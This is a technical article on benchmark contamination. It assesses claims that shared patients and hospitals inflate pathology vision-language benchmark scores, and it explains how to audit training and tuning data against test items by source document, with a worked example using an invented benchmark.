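Zhang and colleagues conclude that shared patients inflate benchmark scores. For their most direct evidence, they tested WSI-LLaVA, a model tuned on WSI-Bench, on SlideBench questions about seen and unseen patients. The model did better on seen patients in all four reported subsets. The last column of the table gives the standard error of each gap, assuming the items are independent; this column is not in the paper.

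| Subset | Seen patients | Unseen patients | Gap, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy questions | 71.8% of 78 | 64.3% of 14 | 7.5 | 13.8 |
| Endometrial cancer | 67.4% of 190 | 61.1% of 36 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Endometrial and colon cancer | 65.9% of 325 | 62.1% of 58 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Diagnosis questions | 64.8% of 233 | 61.4% of 44 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

For the two cancers combined, the standard error follows from the usual formula for a difference between two proportions:

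√(0.659 × 0.341 / 325 + 0.621 × 0.379 / 58) = 0.069.

Every gap is smaller than its standard error. The 95% interval for the combined group runs from about −10 to +17 points, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a moderate loss.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and that the small number of unseen items makes their estimate of the gap imprecise. They rely instead on the gap having the same direction in four subsets, which they call independent but which overlap. Endometrial cancer is part of the combined group. The microscopy and diagnosis questions also appear to be the combined group's items sorted by type, because their results on unseen items (9 correct of 14 and 27 of 44) add up exactly to the combined group's 36 of 58. The table therefore contains roughly one comparison, divided in several ways.

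Subtracting the endometrial cancer results from the combined group's leaves those for colon cancer, where 86 of 135 answers were correct for seen patients and 14 of 22 for unseen patients, or 64% for each. The combined group's 3.8-point gap therefore comes entirely from endometrial cancer and from the different proportions of the two cancers among seen and unseen patients.

It is also unclear how well the test represents the model's usual performance. WSI-LLaVA scored between 61% and 72% on these subsets, while the audit cites a published score of 82.5% on the full benchmark. Questions about these two cancers may be harder, or the team may have run the model differently.

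Using all of SlideBench would make the comparison more precise. If 7.7% of its patients are unseen, as the audit's count implies, it should have about 600 questions on some 57 unseen patients. The standard error of the gap would then be about 2 points, or almost 3 if answers about the same patient have a correlation of 0.1. With that precision, the comparison might detect a gap of 8 points but not one of 4. SlideChat could be the unexposed comparison model, since its training data included none of these patients.

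### Published scores do not follow patient overlap

Zhang and colleagues also compare published scores and argue that the highest occur where patient overlap is greatest. The table below adds scores on a second part of SlideBench, which uses breast biopsies from BCNB, a collection outside TCGA. Most of the scores come from *MLLM-HWSI*.

| Model | SlideBench patients in tuning data | SlideBench, TCGA slides | SlideBench, BCNB slides |
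|---|---|---|---|
| MLLM-HWSI | 92.3% | 89.6% | 68.7% |
| WSI-LLaVA | 92.3% | 82.5% | 55.3% |
| SlideChat | 0% | 81.2% | 54.1% |
| PathGen-LLaVA | 94.3% | 46.5% | 40.1% |
| Quilt-LLaVA | None found | 40.2% | 41.5% |

SlideChat had no patient overlap with the TCGA questions and scored 81.2% on them. PathGen-LLaVA scored 46.5%, despite 94.3% patient overlap. This contrast alone does not refute the audit's claim. *PathGen-1.6M* (2024) describes PathGen-LLaVA as a model built on image-text pairs generated from slides and evaluated on PathMMU, a different pathology test. PathGen-LLaVA's developers did not design it for questions about whole slides, so its low score may have little to do with overlap.

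SlideChat is a better comparison because its design is similar to WSI-LLaVA's. WSI-LLaVA leads it by 1.3 points on TCGA slides and 1.2 points on BCNB slides. If patient overlap had inflated WSI-LLaVA's score, its lead should have been clearly larger on TCGA. However, SlideChat's developers generated its training questions by the same process as the TCGA questions. This gave SlideChat its own advantage on TCGA, which could have offset any benefit to WSI-LLaVA from patient overlap.

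Comparing PathGen-LLaVA with Quilt-LLaVA, both trained on small image regions, gives the opposite result. PathGen-LLaVA leads by 6.3 points on TCGA, which shares its source, but trails by 1.4 on BCNB, a difference of 7.7 points. Quilt-LLaVA was trained on a collection of educational videos, so PathGen-LLaVA had more exposure to both the TCGA archive as a whole and its patients. The comparison is consistent with a source effect but doesn't show whether the effect comes from exposure to the archive or to its patients.

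MLLM-HWSI scores highest on TCGA slides and also leads on BCNB, where overlap with TCGA patients cannot raise its score. It beats WSI-LLaVA by 7.1 points on TCGA and 13.4 on BCNB. Both models have the same patient overlap, so a better design probably explains much of MLLM-HWSI's lead.

### Signs of the hospital in a slide

If the tuning data and the benchmark include slides from the same hospitals, scores could rise even when no patient appears in both, because a model might link the look of a hospital's slides with particular diagnoses. Developers of slide models usually keep the vision encoder fixed during tuning, so the language model receives whatever information the encoder preserves. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of the hospital and the patient in the output of two vision encoders, CONCH and TITAN. They used each one to convert 6,756 slides into vectors and measured how similar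 the vectors were, with 1 as the maximum.

With TITAN, average similarity was 0.23 between slides from different hospitals, 0.74 between slides from different patients at the same hospital, and 0.90 between slides from the same patient. CONCH gave the same order, with smaller differences. The comparison does not match slides by cancer type, and hospitals may specialise in certain cancers, so some of the similarity may come from the disease.

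The team then trained a simple classifier, or linear probe, on 70% of the slides and tested it on the rest. It identified the right patient 20.3% of the time from TITAN vectors, 65 times the rate expected by chance, and 14.0% of the time from CONCH vectors, 45 times chance. The team measured how well the probe identified hospitals using AUROC, the probability that it ranks a slide from a given hospital above a slide from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe reached 0.980 with TITAN and 0.955 with CONCH.

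These results show that the encoders preserve information about patients and hospitals. Zhang and colleagues also describe the results as evidence of memorisation, which does not follow, because two photographs of one person look alike even to someone who has never seen either before. *Biased data, biased AI* reports that features from a network trained only on non-medical pictures could identify a TCGA slide's hospital with 70% accuracy, so the slides themselves must contain visible information about the hospital. A successful probe therefore cannot establish that an encoder trained on the archive, although the audit suggests it might.

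Other studies differ on how far newer encoders suppress these marks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the medical centre significantly influenced every model it tested. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of 14 types of soft-tissue tumour, found TITAN relatively insensitive to how slides were stained and scanned. The two findings are compatible if TITAN identifies hospitals partly by their patients or by how they prepare tissue before staining.

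### Keeping each hospital on one side of the split

An experiment with ordinary image classifiers provides stronger evidence that shared hospitals inflate scores. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks on TCGA slides to predict 58 patient and tumour characteristics, such as genetic mutations and cancer stage, across six types of cancer.

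They first cross-validated the networks on three groups of slides, divided without regard to hospital. They then repeated this with each hospital's slides kept in one group, a form of grouped cross-validation they call preserved-site cross-validation. Assigning hospitals at random could leave most patients with a given characteristic, such as a mutation, in one group, so they used an optimisation program to balance each characteristic across the three groups. The balance was perfect for 32 of the 58 characteristics and noticeably uneven for seven.

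Keeping hospitals apart lowered AUROC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 characteristics that the networks could predict under the ordinary split, 51 had lower scores under the hospital-separated split, and 20 were no longer detectable. Both procedures test the same slides, so harder test images cannot explain the drop. It probably reflects both the loss of a shortcut and difficulty in reading slides from an unfamiliar laboratory.

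The shortcut works because hospitals differ in their patients as well as their slides. In the breast cancer data, only two hospitals had a majority of patients whose disease progressed within three years. A network that recognised those hospitals could predict progression without learning anything about tumours. Howard and colleagues tried to remove the marks by standardising colours, but networks could still identify the hospital with an average AUROC above 0.85, even after conversion to greyscale.

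The soft-tissue study found that classifiers built on newer encoders also perform better on slides from a laboratory whose slides they were trained on. Even for the best models, accuracy fell by 6% to 10% on slides stained at other institutions. Adding a few slides stained elsewhere to the classifier's training data recovered much of the loss.

These experiments used classifiers trained to predict one characteristic at a time. A vision-language benchmark contains many kinds of questions, and the hospital may be a useful clue to a cancer's stage but not to the shape of its cells. The effect on each type of question could be measured by tuning two copies of SlideChat, one with data from the test hospitals and one without, and comparing their scores.

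## How to check overlap by source document

The audit of cancer slides could count shared patients and hospitals because most slides in the archive have a barcode. Most text and code also comes from a source with a number or a name, such as a PubMed article or a GitHub repository. An auditor can list the source document of each test item, do the same for the training data, and compare the lists. This comparison finds shared documents even when the training tasks and the test questions have no wording in common.

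### Tracing both sides to their documents

Source documents are usually easier to identify for the benchmark than for the training data. SQuAD's files give the title of each Wikipedia article, and PubMedQA's give each article's PMID, the number PubMed assigns to it. If a benchmark supplies only passages, an auditor can search the source corpus for each passage and record the page it came from. Some items depend on several documents; BioASQ, for example, can link one question to several abstracts. The auditor should list them all and decide in advance whether one shared abstract is enough to count the item as seen.

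A tuning example may be several steps removed from its source document. For example, one team takes a paragraph from Wikipedia for a reading test, another turns the paragraph into a question-writing task, and a third translates the task into Greek. The auditor has to trace the Greek task back to the Wikipedia article. A collection can also have far fewer sources than tasks. The tuning pool in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* has 309 tasks, but 15 of them are different prompts for AdversarialQA, a group of three datasets whose questions are about passages from SQuAD.

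Synthetic examples also need to be traced to a source document. If a model wrote a question from a supplied text, that text is the source document. If it reworked an existing question, the source is the document used to write the original question. If it wrote from an instruction alone, the auditor should record that no document was supplied, because a blank entry could also mean that nobody recorded the source.

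With both lists in hand, the auditor matches identifiers. Each kind has its own ways of failing.

| Source | Identifier | Why a match may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Page title or page number | Editors rename, merge and split pages |
| PubMed | PMID or DOI | A preprint of the same study has a different DOI |
| GitHub | Repository name and version | Developers copy and rename repositories |
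| COCO | Image number | Other datasets renumber or crop the same photographs |

### Finding copies that have no identifier

A matching identifier is strong evidence of overlap. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), a report on a model that writes computer-checked proofs, treats exact links to a benchmark's source as confirmed overlap and leaves approximate matches for a person to review. An auditor still has to search for text that has lost its identifier, such as an encyclopedia article reposted on a travel site.

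Passage matching finds copies that keep the wording. *Infini-gram mini* describes a search that takes the 50-character stretch starting at each word of a test text and calculates the share of these stretches that occur in the training data. The text is labeled clean below 20%, suspicious from 20% to just under 80%, and dirty at 80% or above. For reading tests, the search is applied to the passage, so it can detect a copied source article.

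Finding paraphrases requires comparing meaning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's open models, describes such a check for all the models' tuning data. The developers split each training prompt and benchmark question into overlapping windows of 512 bytes, roughly 85 English words, and converted each window into a vector. If two windows had a similarity of at least 0.75, or the texts shared at least half of the question's word runs, the developers could send the pair to Claude Opus 4.6. They used that model to assess whether the resemblance was contamination and how severe it was, then removed the worse cases.

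An auditor could use the same method to look for shared sources by asking the judge whether both texts draw on one document. The search would also have to cover the answers in the tuning data, because the Nemotron check compares only prompts and would miss a lighthouse summary in which the model's answer gives the year the last keeper left.

### Three filters on a pool of medical articles

The fullest published example is in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The team continued pre-training two models on medical text, using PubMed abstracts and full articles from PubMed Central, a free archive. They tested the models on PubMedQA and BioASQ, which are built from the same literature. Before training, they ran three filters in order over a pool of about 30 million documents.

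| Filter | Documents it removed | Number | Share of pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source identifiers | Those whose PMID or DOI is on the source list of PubMedQA or BioASQ | 298,142 | 0.99% |
| 13-word runs | Those sharing a run with any test item's question, context or answer | 412,905 | 1.37% |
| Near-duplicates | Those very similar to another document in the pool | 96,318 | 0.32% |
| Total | | 807,365 | 2.68% |

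The identifier filter, or blocklist, can remove a document that shares no wording with the test. For example, a PubMedQA item contains an abstract without its conclusion. If the instruction-tuning pool holds only the discussion section of that article, the section may state the conclusion in other words. A text search would miss this overlap, but the filter would catch it because the PubMed IDs (PMIDs) match.

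Zhao and colleagues blocked all of the roughly 273,500 articles used to build PubMedQA, although experts labelled only 1,000 of its questions and the rest serve mainly for training. Blocking them all still removed less than 1% of the pool.

The number of removals also seems low, so the blocklist may have missed some copies. If the pool contained every PubMedQA abstract, they would account for 273,500 of the 298,142 removals. That would leave only about 24,600 for BioASQ's abstracts and for full-text copies of the source articles for either test. Some listed articles may not have been in the pool, or the filter may have missed records that lacked an identifier. Reporting how many listed articles the filter found would help distinguish these explanations.

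The search for 13-word runs catches copies without an identifier and other articles that quote the same passage. It removed more documents than the blocklist, which had already removed the known sources. Many of these documents probably match a test item only in a stock sentence, such as a statement that all patients gave written consent. The team does not report how many were real copies.

The near-duplicate filter does not use the test at all. It compares the pool's documents with one another by their Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of 5-word runs that two documents share by the number that occur in either:

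J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The filter acts when the similarity between two documents reaches 0.8. MinHash estimates this similarity from a short summary of each document, which avoids comparing every pair in full. The filter limits how often the model trains on one text, but it cannot identify a leftover copy of a test's source. The blocklist removes the original before the filter runs, so a copy may have nothing left in the pool to match. Comparing the pool with the blocked documents would solve this problem.

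The study did not train a model on the unfiltered pool, so it does not show how much the shared documents would have raised scores. After training on the filtered pool, Llama 3.1 8B gained 4.3 points on PubMedQA, 4.9 on MedQA and 4.1 on MedMCQA. MedQA and MedMCQA consist of medical exam questions and have no source articles in PubMed. Since the gains are similar, any overlap that survived the filters probably added little to the PubMedQA score.

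### Using the same filters on tuning data

A developer can use a blocklist on tuning data if each example still records its source document. The developer then removes every example based on a listed document. This is stricter than holding out datasets by name.

Many tuning examples are shorter than 13 words, so the 13-word search can't match them. The developer should look up the source passage for each short example and search for that instead.

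Jaccard similarity also fails when one text is much shorter than the other. Suppose a tuning task quotes a 250-word abstract from a 4,000-word article. The abstract has 246 runs of five words and the article has 3,996. If every run in the abstract also occurs in the article, the similarity is 246 / 3,996, or about 0.06, far below the threshold of 0.8. Dividing instead by the number of runs in the shorter text gives 1, which correctly identifies the abstract as copied from the article.

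The way developers prepare benchmark text for an overlap search can also hide shared sources. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents a training dataset made mainly from openly licensed text, describes an index of 13-word runs from test items. To keep only text unique to the tests, its developers deleted any run that also occurred in the same benchmark's training questions. This removes standard instructions, but if a benchmark has training and test questions about the same passage, it also removes that passage from the index, so the search can't find it in other data.

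### What a clean scan of items leaves open

Most developers still look for copied items. *K2-Horizon* searched its pre-training data for 8-token runs from 208 benchmarks, but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. Anyone who tests the models on one of the other 190, or reuses the data, should therefore check for overlap again. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic language models, describes training on part of the K2-Horizon data, which its developers first screened against their own benchmarks.

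*From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* compared about six million tuning examples with six benchmarks and found no exact duplicates. On five of the benchmarks, fewer than 1% of items shared a 13-word run with the tuning data. On the sixth, the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, 275 of 1,324 items (20.8%) did. The paper notes that such matches can come from repeated templates or mathematical expressions, and leaves these cases for further review. It also describes a search for paraphrases but gives no counts.

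The paper also argues that some of its tuning collections cannot contain questions from GPQA, IFEval or MuSR, because the collections were complete by 2021, before those tests were written. The dates rule out shared questions but not shared source documents, which may be older than both the tuning tasks and the tests.

The absence of exact duplicates therefore does not rule out shared sources. The tuning pool includes several Wikipedia datasets, such as SQuAD and DROP. Someone who tuned a model on this pool and tested it on a new set of Wikipedia questions would not know which questions drew on source texts already used in the pool. Even for the six benchmarks in the audit, the counts do not show whether a tuning task and a test question cover the same theorem or fact in different words.

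### A puzzle collection on both sides

A team can miss a shared source even when its own records could have revealed it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which tuned models to reason in Greek, did not check its pool of ProofWriter puzzles, and the pool led to 175 matches among 450 logic items. The mathematics and commonsense tests had no matches.

The overlap was worse in the full set of logic items. The team removed 782 items, or 59% of the set, because they matched the training data, and kept the other 544. But the team also recorded an origin for every training example that had a reasoning trace. Comparing those origins with the names of the test sources would have shown, without any text search, that both the training data and the test set drew on ProofWriter.

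The same study found that training data and a benchmark can share an origin even when they share no document. The team used one family of commercial models to write the reasoning in its training data and to translate a mathematics test from English into Greek. The untuned model scored 4.9 points lower on these translations than on problems translated by people, while three tuned versions scored 1.1 to 2.8 points higher on the machine translations. Tuning had apparently adapted the models to the way that family writes Greek. The human and machine translations covered different problems, but a difference in difficulty would have moved the untuned and tuned models' scores in the same direction. For synthetic data, the record should therefore name both the model that wrote the text and the document that model worked from.

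### Missing records and reposted text

Outsiders can check a benchmark for overlap by source document only if its makers release the source of each item. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (Li and Huang, 2026) presents a multiple-choice test on Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling based on the time of birth. Li and Huang generated the questions from classical texts and textbooks but left the source of each item out of the public files.

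The missing field matters a great deal in this test because 975 (94%) of the 1,038 questions in the final set that ask for an interpretation of a particular birth chart come from four works. A model trained on those four books would have seen the source of almost every such question. Li and Huang list contamination as unknown and note that their statistics do not account for questions that share a source or a chart. Without the field, outsiders cannot easily correct for this or compare scores book by book.

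Restoring the field after release requires a search for each passage, and some text exists in too many places for a search to identify one source. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) reports a comparison of 89 million web documents with sentences from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in many languages. Only one sentence made up a whole web document. A search for the first 50 characters of each sentence anywhere in a document found 7,102 matches among the 22,133 sentences long enough to test. Removing one official copy of the declaration would hardly reduce a model's exposure to it. The auditor should group all copies of such a text under one entry and count the text as seen if any copy remains.

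Synthetic data without a recorded source is harder to trace. A generated question may share only a name and a date with the article it was generated from. An embedding search can suggest likely articles, but several pages may contain the same fact. If nobody can tell which page the question came from, the auditor should report it as unresolved, since counting it as clean would understate the overlap.

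### Matches that reveal no answer

Many text matches are irrelevant to the test question. The Jais 3 team found 111,089 lines in their training data that matched a benchmark. Of these, 95,400 (86%) matched only text such as verses of the Quran, sayings of the Prophet or standard instructions, which occur in thousands of documents. One such text matched 11,485 documents. The team kept the 95,400 lines and removed the other 15,689.

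Keeping matching verses is reasonable if the aim is to remove leaked questions. In a source audit, though, a verse may be the document that a question is about. If a test asks which chapter a verse comes from, the training text gives the answer only if it names the chapter along with the verse. The auditor should therefore record the match and note separately whether the training text contains the answer.

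*Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) is a good model for this. Its benchmark asks a system to find program code that fits a written request, and 22.83% of the items in one part of the benchmark matched the training data. The paper splits that figure into matches in the code only (14.15%), the request only (6.60%), and both (2.08%). All 46 matching requests were short, generic titles such as "Copy an array". The breakdown suggests that the overlap is mostly common phrases and standard code, although the total alone could be mistaken for a serious leak.

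*Latxa* (2024), a report on a language model for Basque, describes a similar result for reading and exam questions. The developers found substantial overlap with QNLI, even for long runs of words, but when they read the matches, they found no answers attached.

Removing every match can also damage the training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a model that detects harmful requests. Its training data pairs harmful Russian examples with harmless ones on the same topic, so that the model does not treat the topic alone as a sign of harm. The developers found that a strict rule for near matches deleted too many of the harmless examples. For the largest part of the data, they removed only exact copies and flagged near matches for review.

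A source audit can also exclude usable tuning data if it blocks a whole corpus. Blocking only SQuAD's articles leaves about 95% of the 10,000 top-ranked Wikipedia articles available for tuning, while blocking all of Wikipedia would remove them all.

### Scores with and without the shared documents

Once the auditor has sorted the test items, the easiest step is to score the groups separately. For HiveTraceGuard-Pro, removing 199 exact matches from one test of harmful prompts left 1,765 items and changed the F1 score from 0.8229 to 0.8230. Since the matches made up about a tenth of the test, a large advantage on them would have visibly affected the score, unless they were also harder than the rest.

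Comparing the model with an unexposed one helps rule out that explanation. If the result still matters, for instance because two models are close on a leaderboard, the developer can retrain without the shared documents.

A single retraining run is not enough. The Greek study's developers trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and some of the starting values. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. With a standard deviation of σ between runs, the study estimates the number of runs needed for each version as

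n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²,

where Δ is the difference to be detected. Using the study's σ of 4.4 points, a difference of 5 points would take about 16 runs of each version. A comparison of seen and unseen items should need fewer, because an unlucky run probably lowers both groups and part of the loss cancels out.

### When the training data is closed

Many developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot compare it with the benchmark. They can still look for signs of exposure in the model's behaviour. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* describes one method, CoDeC, which measures how much probability the model assigns to a test item, first alone and then with a few other items from the same dataset placed before it.

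If the dataset is new to the model, the other items usually help, because they show the format, the vocabulary and the style. If the model has trained on the dataset, it already knows these things. The extra items can then disrupt its recall of the text it memorised, and the probability falls. The CoDeC score is the share of items for which this happens:

score = (items whose probability falls) / (all items).

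The same reasoning explains the scores of up to 60% on related but unseen data. A model that has read thousands of encyclopedia articles learns little about their style from a few more. The added items barely help, so small disturbances lower the probability the model assigns to many test items.

An auditor could add a control to separate familiarity with the corpus from exposure to the test's own articles. Suppose a Wikipedia test scores 62%, and a matching set of questions about articles created after the model's training scores 60%. The model is then probably familiar with Wikipedia in general. If the new set scored only 30%, exposure to the older articles or questions would be more likely. The method still gives one figure for a group of items, so it cannot identify individual documents. It also requires the model's probabilities for the test text, which many commercial services do not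 provide.

### An audit of 500 questions

Harbour Reader, a benchmark invented for this example, has 500 questions, five on each of 100 Wikipedia articles. A developer wants to know how much it overlaps with a tuning set of 40,000 examples. Of these, 30,000 have a recorded source and 10,000 do not.

Matching page titles finds 21 of the 100 articles in the tuning data. The auditor finds three more by looking up pages that editors have renamed. A passage search of the 10,000 examples with no recorded source turns up eight more possible articles, but two match only on a quotation from a shipping law, so the auditor accepts six. An embedding search turns up another six possible articles. A reader confirms three of them and cannot decide about the other three.

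The tuning data therefore covers 33 articles for certain and possibly 36. For one of the 33, all five test questions appear in the tuning data almost word for word. The auditor reports these as item overlap and excludes them from the source comparison. This leaves 160 questions on 32 articles with source overlap only, 15 unresolved questions on three articles, and 320 questions on 64 articles with no overlap found.

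The developer then tunes a second copy of the base model on the same tasks, but replaces all examples about the 36 articles with examples about other Wikipedia articles.

| Model | 160 questions with shared articles | 320 questions with no overlap found |
|---|---|---|
| Original tuning data | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Shared articles replaced | 72.5% | 67.5% |

The estimated effect of having seen an article is

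(80.0 − 70.0) − (72.5 − 67.5) = 5 points.

Since 32% of the questions have source overlap only, this would add 0.32 × 5 = 1.6 points to the overall score.

The estimate is imprecise. If the two copies disagree on a fifth of the questions in each group, its standard error is 4.3 points when the questions are independent. It rises to 5.1 points with five questions per article and a correlation of 0.1 between questions from the same article. The 95% interval then runs from about −5 to +15 points, not counting variation between training runs. Four times as many articles would halve the standard error. The developer can confidently report that the overlap exists, but not that it raised the score.

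The published audit should let someone else repeat the count. For example, *AssetForge* (2026), which describes training data for business software agents, compares 12,000 tuning examples with 600 benchmark tasks and records the thresholds, the code for standardising text, the task numbers and a digital fingerprint of each training file. Readers can use the fingerprint to confirm that the audited file is the one the developers used. For Harbour Reader, the developer would publish the same details, along with the date of the Wikipedia copy, the list of shared articles and the following figures.

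| Figure | Harbour Reader |
|---|---|
| Test questions traced to a document | 500 of 500, from 100 articles |
| Tuning examples with a recorded source | 30,000 of 40,000 |
| Tuning examples known to come from Wikipedia | 24,000 |
| Tuning examples about the 33 shared articles | 990, an average of 30 per article |
| Questions copied or closely reworded | 5 (1%) |
| Questions sharing only a source article | 160 (32%) |
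| Questions with unresolved overlap | 15 (3%) |
| Questions with no overlap found | 320 (64%) |
| Shared articles whose tuning examples state a tested answer | 14 of 32 |
| Estimated effect per question with a shared article | 5 points (−5 to +15) |
| Training runs per version | 1 |
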